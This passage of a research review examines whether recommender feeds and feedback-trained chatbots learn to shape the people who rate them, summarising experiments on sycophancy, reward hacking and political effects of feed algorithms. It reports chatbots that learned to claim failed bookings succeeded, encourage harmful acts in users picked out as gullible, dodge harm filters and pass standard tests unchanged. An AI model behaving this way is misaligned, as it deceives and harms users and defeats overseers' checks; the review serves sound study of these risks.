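- **Booking help:** the user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking. The booking tool always fails, but the user can't see the error.
- **Advice on actions:** the user is unsure whether to try something harmful. If they do try it, the simulation gives them a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
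- **Political questions:** the user's question reveals their politics, and they like a chatbot that agrees.

The original chatbot behaved well in almost every case, apart from some bad advice on actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one conversation, the chatbot encouraged a pharmacist with a gambling problem to take medication from work and sell it. In others, it said failed bookings had gone through, left out the risks of harmful actions, or agreed with extreme political views.

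Much of this is feedback gaming that doesn't lastingly shape the evaluator. The therapy users wanted approval before the conversation began, and the chatbot learned to give it. In booking help, the chatbot is rewarded for shaping users, since it gives them a false belief that improves its rating, although they will presumably find out. Advice on actions is closest to Russell's argument, because the chatbot influences what users do, and the result changes how they rate it later. But the researchers call this setting unrealistic, because harmful actions reliably lead to better ratings.

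### Picking out the 2%

Most real people who ask for help with a drinking problem would not reward a chatbot for telling them to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their therapy-talk experiment with a mixture of simulated users. Some were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, and the rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat nearly everyone else properly.

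In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the profiles differed only in whether the person liked red or blue. The chatbot learned to use the colour to tell the two groups apart, and did so faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility. The researchers suggest that calling users gullible may have made the original model more careful with them.

In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to infer from the conversation which users were gameable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Knowledge of the user thus made the harm more selective, which spares most users but makes the problem harder for a developer to notice.

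The experiments give less information about model size and planning horizon. Training also greatly increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). But the researchers put less effort into tuning these runs, and describe the results as lower bounds. The runs show that the problem isn't limited to one small model, but not whether it gets worse with size.

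Training chatbots over longer horizons, of up to ten steps, did not clearly increase harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. The researchers blame unstable training and expect better methods to produce more effective manipulation. They may be right, because the long-horizon feed on the circle had only six kinds of content mix to choose from, which is much easier to optimise than ten rounds of conversation. For now, the chatbot result doesn't support the claim that a longer horizon makes harmful behaviour worse.

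### Safeguards that failed and tests that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues mixed in two public datasets designed to teach safe behaviour. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations.

The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a harm score from 1 to 5. In a fourth version, they kept the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting.

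When the chatbot helped with bookings, filtering could stop it from lying about them, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter struggled to catch such replies, even though its input included the failed tool calls and its instructions described hiding an error as deceptive. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

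Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. The researchers used a test of toxic language and two tests of sycophancy, one of which checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong answer. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not fix the behaviour.

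The likely reason is that the tests don't contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies. Steady sycophancy scores across chatbot generations are therefore weak evidence that targeted feedback gaming isn't growing.

### Capability and flawed targets

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*) varied capability much more directly, though in tasks where no person gives feedback. They wrote nine flawed targets for programs that controlled traffic, set COVID restrictions, played an Atari game or gave insulin to a simulated patient. They varied the size of the programs' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

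For five of the nine targets, training led to poor results on the true goal. For four of those five, the results worsened abruptly once the network reached a certain size. In one traffic task, the true goal was short journeys but the target was a high average speed. Smaller networks let a car join the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because most cars no longer had to slow down, but the stopped car never finished its journey.

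Abrupt changes like this are hard to forecast, because a long record of small effects would give little warning. But greater capability didn't always hurt the true goal, which in the Atari game was to score points. When the target was to survive while shooting as little as possible, larger networks both survived longer and scored more points.

Work from 2026 on language models is just as mixed. It mostly concerns reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is meant to measure. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a set of visible tests and then checked their programs against hidden ones. Weak and strong models both did well on the visible tests, but the strong ones did better on the hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores therefore shrank with capability, but it never reached zero. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026),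 larger models also hacked less, but the rate was still 11.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a better-designed reward and clean data.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold similar to the one in the traffic task. In one environment, visible hacking appeared only in models large enough to show signs of predicting what a flawed evaluator would accept.

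More reinforcement learning may have a different effect from more general ability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared the language model DeepSeek-V3 with a sibling that had been through further reinforcement learning. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this research, the rate of hacking was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for the sibling. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence about one family of models and draws no general conclusion about scale. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that models that can do the task properly have less to gain from cheating, while more training on a flawed score gives them more practice at cheating.

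### Serving existing tastes or changing them

That pattern leads to a rival prediction. As optimisers improve, they may serve people's existing tastes so well that there is little left to gain by changing them. The gain from changing someone is roughly:

gain = H × (b − a) − c

Here a is the average score per step when the system serves the person's present tastes as well as it can, and b is the average score per step once their tastes have changed. H is the number of steps left after the change, and c is the score lost in making it. A better optimiser raises a, which reduces the gain unless b rises as well. How b − a changes depends on why the system scores higher with the changed person.

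Suppose the reason is that they are easier to predict, as with the earlier user who wanted football on some evenings and politics on others. If the feed is right half the time, making that user want only politics could raise its accuracy from 50% to 100%. A feed that has the football fixtures and the user's plans might already be right 95% of the time, so changing the user could add at most five points. In this case, more knowledge of the person weakens the incentive to change them.

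In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users' unpredictability is pure chance, so a feed can't reduce it by learning more about them. Real people are unpredictable partly because the feed lacks information about them, so the simulation probably overstates how much a very well-informed feed would gain from making people predictable.

The rival prediction is weaker when shaping simply makes a person want more. If someone is happy with one hour of videos a day, perfect recommendations can fill that hour. Making them want three hours gains two more, however good the recommendations already are. Scores such as viewing time and return visits have plenty of room to rise this way, whereas prediction accuracy can't exceed 100%.

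It also fails when good service can't earn a good score. In the booking task, the tool never works, so an honest chatbot can only report that the booking failed. In the real world, a more capable chatbot might find another way to book the flight, and *SpecBench* gives some reason to expect stronger models to do more of the real work. But Williams and colleagues left no honest way to complete the booking. Extra skill wouldn't help an honest chatbot much in therapy conversations either, because the gameable users want approval for something harmful.

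Higher engagement from a longer planning horizon is ambiguous evidence that a recommender shapes its users. *RecoMind* (2025), which describes a method for training large recommenders with reinforcement learning, points out that short-term methods can produce repetitive, narrow feeds. Planning ahead might therefore keep people watching just by adding variety, without changing what they like.

One way to separate the two explanations is to train the same optimiser twice, once on simulated users whose tastes can change and once on users whose tastes are fixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans use this comparison to define manipulation. In their definition, a feed exploits its influence if it would have learned to act differently had its recommendations not affected people's tastes. But the scores they report compare the feed with random recommendations and the crude rule. Training increasingly strong optimisers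 on both kinds of user would show whether the gain from changing users' tastes grows or shrinks.

The answer would still depend on the simulated users. KuaiSim, a popular simulator for testing recommenders, can predict clicks, likes and when a user will leave. In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), its users leave early when the feed is repetitive because a penalty in the simulation makes them leave. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) reports that clicks in KuaiSim varied little from user to user. If everyone clicks on much the same things, a feed gains little by learning individual tastes, so tests based on those clicks would understate the value of serving people well.

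Simulators that learn from real data depend less on their designers' assumptions. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes one that predicts a person's next reaction from their history. When the researchers changed past five-star ratings to one star, the predicted reactions changed accordingly. But a one-star rating is evidence of what someone already dislikes, so this test shows that the simulator can infer tastes from a history, not that it can predict how a month of chess videos would change them. For that, its designers would need measurements of how much real feeds change people's tastes.

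## How much do recommender feeds change their users?

The designer of a simulation decides how easily its users change. To find out how easily real people change, researchers have altered the feeds of thousands of volunteers and compared them with volunteers whose feeds stayed the same. Researchers assign the feeds at random, so any later difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the feed. Random assignment also avoids a problem with platform-wide trends, which can shift because different people have joined or left, even if no individual user has changed.

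Russell's argument holds only if the feed changes its users, that change raises the feed's later score, and training selects for that change. Most of the experiments test only whether users change.

### Switching on X's algorithm

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first, and the "For you" tab showed an algorithm's selection, which included posts from other accounts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to one of the tabs and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. X took no part in the study. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, and about 85% said they had kept to their tab always or most of the time.

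About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. For these 1,206 people, the study tested the effect of switching the algorithm on. Those who moved to the algorithm differed from those who stayed on the chronological feed in several ways (the brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well):

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime (0.7 to 8.7).
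- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2).
- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (1.8 to 13.0).

The researchers also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, which moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

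Party loyalty did not change, and neither did affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. The estimate for the two combined was −0.004 standard deviations.

An average shift could come from a slight change in many people or a large change in a few. When Gauthier and colleagues split the sample by party, the effect appeared among Republicans and independents but hardly at all among Democrats. However, the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

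### Why switching it off did not reverse the shift

The other 3,759 participants had already been using the algorithm. If it influenced people only while they used it, switching them to the chronological feed should have moved their opinions back by about 0.12 standard deviations. Instead, the index moved 0.02 in the conservative direction. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.04, which is too small for a full reversal to have gone undetected.

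Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. The algorithm made posts from political activists 27% more common and posts from news organisations 58% less common. It also made conservative posts 20% more common and liberal posts 3% more common. Some users who saw the activists' posts began to follow the activists. Among people who moved to the algorithmic feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, a difference of 3.7 points (0.5 to 7.0).

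Posts from followed accounts keep appearing after a user leaves the algorithmic feed. To measure this, the researchers examined each person's chronological feed, whichever tab that person had used. After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, people's chronological feeds had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched to it. The two groups had shown no such difference before the experiment. People who had used the algorithmic feed for years would have built up a list of followed accounts in the same way, and switching to the chronological tab left that list in place.

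This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned people to a tab, but people had chosen their original tab themselves. Those who turn down the default algorithm may, for example, care more about control and react differently to the same posts. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they could not adjust for unmeasured ones. They also didn't turn the algorithm on and then off again for the same people, which would have shown directly whether the new opinions lasted.

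Freitas-Groff's distinction between information and preferences also applies here. Someone who starts following a conservative activist may have the same tastes as before and have found a new source that suits them. Users' opinions about Trump and Ukraine shifted too, so more changed than the list of accounts they followed, but information from a new source could also have caused that shift.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

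Before the X experiment, the best-known results came from a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which researchers gave some users a chronological feed for three months. The study included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The researchers had expected polarisation to fall (Tech Policy Press, *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*). But they found no significant change in polarisation or other key political attitudes, even though the chronological feed changed how much political content people saw.

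That experiment tested switching an algorithm off. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about followed accounts, it would have missed most of any influence the algorithm had already had. The finding is good evidence that removing the algorithm doesn't quickly undo polarisation, but much weaker evidence that the algorithm never contributed to it.

A companion study removed most reshared posts from users' feeds for three months. It also found no significant effect on polarisation or political attitudes, but users knew less about the news afterwards, according to *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a summary from CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina.

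In another part of the project, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo chamber theory, which holds that people grow more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. The study covered 23,377 Facebook users. For the treatment group, the researchers pushed down all posts from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's political leaning, whether or not the posts were about politics. The share of content from like-minded sources fell from 54% to 36%, and the number of posts from those sources fell from 143 a day to 92.

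After up to three months, the researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight main attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction, and seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03.

These results conflict with the X experiment less than they seem to. Both studies found no change in affective polarisation. Nyhan and colleagues scored political opinions by how well they fitted a person's existing ideology, so a shift to the right would raise conservatives' scores and lower liberals', and the two changes would largely cancel out. The Facebook study was therefore well suited to detecting polarisation, but could have missed a general shift in one direction like the one on X.

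The amount of political content also differed. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, and about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X. The two teams classified posts differently, but that can't plausibly explain a gap this large. Changing how political posts are ranked affects much less of a feed when so few of its posts are political.

Nyhan and colleagues also caution that their experiment couldn't measure the effects of years of earlier Facebook use, and that showing people less like-minded content might reduce polarisation by less than showing them more would increase it. They chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it for ethical reasons.

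### Slanted videos and hostile posts

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) increased people's exposure to one side of an issue in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three experiments, participants saw an opening video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video in the balanced version, compared with three in the slanted version. A fourth experiment used fixed sequences of videos, some of which became steadily more extreme. The four experiments had 8,883 participants, and sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

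The slanted recommendations had a detectable effect on the attitudes of only two groups, both in one of the minimum-wage experiments. On a scale from 0 to 1, conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who began with a conservative video moved 0.05. The first three experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04. In the gun-control experiment, the confidence interval for conservatives reached no higher than 0.04, equivalent to about 16% of them moving one step on every five-point question. The increasingly extreme sequences had no more effect than the steady ones.

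However, the slanted version was a weak treatment. It raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points, and lowered the liberal share of those that conservatives chose by 12. Over four choices, that is about a quarter of a liberal video more for each liberal and half a liberal video fewer for each conservative. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that months or years of exposure might have a larger effect. Their result still counts against the idea that a feed can radicalise most viewers in one sitting.

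A more targeted change had a clearer effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 X users before the 2024 election. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and marked the post as hostile if it expressed at least four. The extension left the feed unchanged for three days, then for a week either moved hostile posts down the feed or added more of them.

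On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the version published in *Science* in 2025, describes the shift as about two points and estimates that US partisans took roughly three years to drift apart by that much.

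Part of the effect may fade quickly. When asked within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 3.24 degrees warmer and reported less anger and sadness. The differences in anger and sadness were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment.

The extension removed 91% of the hostile posts people would have seen, but added only 23% more. Removing and adding posts had effects of similar size, so adding a hostile post appears to have had more than four times the effect of removing one. The confidence intervals are wide, and the added posts came from other participants' feeds, so the true ratio could be very different. But the estimate is consistent with the X experiment and the caution from Nyhan and colleagues. If adding content has a larger effect than removing it, experiments that remove content will underestimate the feed's original effect.

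The longest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), ran for six months. It used a browser extension to change the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 election. The experiment tested five alternatives to the normal ranking. One promoted posts showing qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added news from reliable sources. On average, the five reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05), including a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the ordinary feed.

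Six months of treatment thus had about the same effect as one week in the study by Piccardi and colleagues. The treatments differed too much for a direct comparison, but the results don't suggest that the effect of a changed feed simply adds up week after week.

### Did the changes raise the feed's later score?

All of these experiments also reported how a change to the feed affected engagement while it was in place:

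| Experiment | Change to the feed | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on | Up 0.14 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.25) |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off | Down 0.06 standard deviations (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm switched off | Substantially less time on the platforms |
| Reshares study summarised by CITAP | Most reshared posts removed | Fewer clicks and reactions |
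| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer posts from like-minded sources | No significant change in time spent |
| Liu and colleagues | More slanted recommendations | Up 7.3 minutes in one group of moderates, down 4.9 in another |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More or fewer hostile posts | No significant change in the 2024 version |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Up 0.32 minutes a day on X, down 0.37 on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit |

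The figures in the table come from periods when the groups still had different feeds, so they combine the effect of showing people different posts with any effect of changing the people themselves. Separating the two requires a test like Google's with search ads, where both groups ended up on the same version.

In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but switching it off lowered engagement by only 0.06. We would expect this gap if the accounts that long-term users had found through the algorithm also made their chronological feed more engaging. In that case, the algorithm's influence on whom people follow would be rewarded shaping. But the gap could easily be chance, and different kinds of people had chosen each feed before the experiment.

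The Facebook experiment provides weak evidence in the other direction. When Facebook reduced the supply of like-minded posts for three months, participants became more likely to react to the ones they still saw. The rate of comments and reshares rose by 0.13 standard deviations (0.08 to 0.17). If seeing like-minded posts creates an appetite for them, reactions should have become less likely. Participants also became slightly less likely to engage with posts from the other side. Perhaps only the most appealing like-minded posts survived the downranking, in which case the higher rate is little evidence about people's tastes. But these results don't indicate that Facebook had created the preference, and Nyhan and colleagues suggest that what people see on social media may reflect their identity more than it shapes their views.

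There is also little evidence that polarised users are worth more to a platform. The alternative rankings tested by Stray and colleagues reduced polarisation while increasing the time people spent on X, though time on the other two platforms fell. The re-ranking experiment on X is harder to interpret because its two versions report different results. The 2024 version reports no significant effect on time spent, likes or shares. In the published version, according to ScienceBlog, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, but engaged slightly more often with the posts they saw. Such a loss would give X a reason to show hostile posts, but it would not show that people who dislike the other party more go on to use X more.

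### Did training select for the changes?

In their experiments, Nyhan, Liu, Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues chose how to change the feed. Their results show how people respond to a given mix of content, but not which mix training would produce. Experiments by Gauthier, Guess and their colleagues tested the companies' own trained algorithms, so their results are more relevant to this report's question.

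X's algorithm shifted users' opinions, but this may have been incidental shaping, a side effect that did not help the algorithm meet its objective. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological one. A model trained to predict immediate reactions will favour posts that get many of them, and many of those posts came from entertainers and political activists. Some of the tilt towards conservative posts could also come from weights that people at X set, rather than from training.

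The changes in opinion fit a side effect better than they fit Russell's account. If the algorithm were making users more extreme so that they clicked more predictably, we would expect liberals to move left, conservatives to move right, and polarisation to rise. On X, polarisation stayed the same and Democrats hardly moved. Seven weeks may be too short for the effect Russell describes to appear, but the shift that did occur does not match it.

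Piccardi and colleagues found something similar when they looked at individual posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. About a third of the political posts in participants' feeds were hostile, so an algorithm that promotes political posts because people react to them will still promote many hostile ones.

None of these experiments shows that training selected for a change in users. That would require comparing two versions of a feed that differ in whether training could reward the change. The clearest case of such selection is still Google's work on search ads, where it was deliberate.

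### Stronger ranking models as a natural experiment

If more capable feeds shape people more, a platform's influence should grow when it adopts a stronger ranking model. Companies have been making such changes, as when X built its language model Grok into the code that ranks posts. Because companies make these changes for reasons unrelated to research, researchers could use them as natural experiments, but none of these studies compares a platform's influence before and after one.

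We also can't make the comparison by lining up the existing results. Three of the studies took place partly or wholly on X between 2023 and early 2025, but each changed the feed in a different way and measured different opinions. The political setting changed too. Gauthier and colleagues finished their experiment about a year before Elon Musk, X's owner, publicly endorsed Trump. Because of these differences, we could not detect even a doubling of the algorithm's influence over that period.

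The 2023 experiment on X was too imprecise to be a good baseline for the obvious next step, repeating it with a newer algorithm. If the repeat were the same size, the effect on the opinion index would have to grow from 0.12 to about 0.29 standard deviations for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Even if the repeat had no error, the effect would have to reach about 0.24, because the uncertainty in the 2023 figure would remain. A 50% rise in influence would probably go undetected, though it would matter a great deal across a whole platform. The survey would also need new questions, since opinions about the Trump investigations in 2023 have no exact equivalent today.

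It would be better to compare the two models at the same time, in an A/B test that gives some people the old ranking model and others the new one. A survey of about 4,400 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, half the size of the effect on X. Both groups would still follow the accounts that the old model had led them to, so the comparison would measure only what the new model added. The company would need to keep the groups separate for weeks or months and ask about opinions as well as count clicks.

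Outside researchers can't swap a platform's ranking model for an older one on their own. Browser extensions let them reorder posts or add others without the platform's permission, but the one that Stray and colleagues used received only the top 30 to 50 posts that each platform had already selected. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, points out that experiments on a platform's own features generally need its cooperation, and that companies rarely agree. Companies can also change an algorithm without telling anyone, even in the middle of a study, so outsiders may not know when a platform has started using a stronger model.

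## How much do chatbots change the people who rate them?

Chatbots are easier than feeds for outside researchers to study. Companies sell access to their language models, so a researcher can instruct one version of GPT‑4o to flatter people and another to challenge them, then randomly assign volunteers to each. These experiments show that a short conversation can change what people think about the topic, and that people often rate a chatbot higher when it takes their side. There is much less evidence that being changed this way leads people to give higher ratings later, which rewarded shaping requires.

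### Misleading raters without changing them

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), an early study, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. People judged the model's answers from before and after this training, on problems with known solutions. The raters' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose by 24% on a question-answering task and 18% on a programming task. The researchers used ordinary rewards and did not set out to train a deceptive model.

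This is feedback gaming. It makes ratings less reliable, but the raters need not have changed, because a more convincing wrong answer can fool someone whose judgment is as good as before. Later experiments were about personal advice, where there is often no correct answer to check and a chatbot may affect how people see their own behaviour.

### Taking the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how often chatbots side with their users. The 11 models tested, including versions of GPT‑4o, Claude and Gemini, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

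On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48% higher. The researchers plot this gap as a difference from the human rate, so they seem to mean 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, which for the typical model were just 885 of 3,027.

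The models also sided with people who had behaved badly. The researchers collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where readers had agreed that the poster was. On average, the models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

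Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, without being told the verdict. They read one reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after sycophantic replies than after critical ones, on a scale from 1 to 7, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

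| | Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
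| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

The effects on judgment were at most half as large in the live chat as in the first experiment, probably because people know more about their own quarrels than about a story they have just read. Still, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were 25% more certain that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they asked for fairly minor and ambiguous conflicts, partly so that people's beliefs would have room to change, so the effect may be smaller when someone has already made up their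 mind.

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Telling people whether a reply came from an AI or a human did not significantly change its effect on their judgment, although they trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower.

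The higher quality ratings don't show that anyone changed, because people may already have liked agreement. The stronger belief in being right is a change in the person, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether it affects later ratings, so it may be incidental shaping. Trust is a better candidate for rewarded shaping. Someone who trusts a chatbot more may rate its next answer higher, and someone who returns gives it more chances to earn good ratings. But participants reported only what they expected to do, right after a single exchange.

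The sycophantic and critical replies also both took a side, so the experiments can't show how either compares with getting no advice. The results would look the same if the sycophantic replies had no effect and the critical ones made people doubt themselves.

### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included a group that didn't use a chatbot. They recruited 1,510 US adults and gave each person ten decisions from a set of 30. The decisions included how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to invest some money, and how much tax someone owes. Most involved real payments.

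Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then made their final choice right away. For others, they chatted for up to four minutes with a chatbot based on GPT‑4o or GPT‑5.2 before choosing. The chatbot had either ordinary instructions or an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measures. On average, 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. The extra instruction increased the share of supporting points to 77%.

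Conlon and Schwardmann measured the effect on choices by comparing people who initially leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, to about 0.81, with each group moving about 0.11 towards the other. After the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about 1.00, not significantly different from the gap without a chat.

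A sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push people further toward those leanings.

This is probably because the chatbot also gave people information. Someone who is leaning one way has usually thought of reasons for it, so they may learn more from the 38% of considerations on the other side. For example, when one participant was leaning towards signing up for more paid counting jobs, the chatbot agreed that this could boost their earnings but warned that repetitive tasks can feel longer than expected. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a chat with the ordinary version.

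### Why the two experiments disagree

Much of the conflict between the two experiments disappears when similar chatbots are compared. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a critical one. The closest comparison in the other experiment is between the more sycophantic chatbot and the ordinary one, where the extra sycophancy widened the gap between the two groups by about 0.18 standard deviations. Both experiments suggest that more sycophancy leaves people more attached to their own side.

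Comparing a chatbot with no chat shows whether using it distorts people's decisions overall. Comparing two versions of the chatbot is more relevant to blind selection, because it shows what happens when training or an A/B test favours the more flattering one. A chatbot could improve people's decisions overall while selection gradually made it less helpful.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used GPT‑4o to build a sycophantic chatbot and a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did.

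This may mean that much of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the critical replies. But they also found that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. If that happened here, the neutral chatbot also affirmed people somewhat, and the comparison would understate the effect of sycophancy. The two teams also asked different questions, and someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

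The effect also depends on the task. A chatbot helping with a tax estimate can see the whole problem and add facts. When the user asks about a quarrel, it gets only one side of the story, and the user's self-respect is at stake. In the conflict experiments, sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which the user was most likely to be missing. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or ego is involved.

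Finally, the researchers measured different outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded which way each person leaned before the chat and what they decided afterwards, usually with money at stake. Cheng and colleagues mainly compared what the groups said about themselves after the chat. A conversation may easily change how someone feels about a quarrel for the next hour without changing whether they eventually apologise.

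### Do people want more flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann found that users did not prefer a more sycophantic chatbot. If users preferred ever more sycophantic chatbots, training harder on their ratings would produce ever more sycophancy. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. About 65% of answers favoured using the same chatbot again. The extra sycophancy lowered this share by 1.5 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Using GPT‑5.2 instead of GPT‑4o had a larger effect, raising the share by about 5 percentage points.

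Ibrahim and colleagues found more demand for sycophancy when the subject was personal. They had 500 people discuss a situation from their own lives with three unlabelled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral, and one that challenged them. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, rather than that its advice was the most useful.

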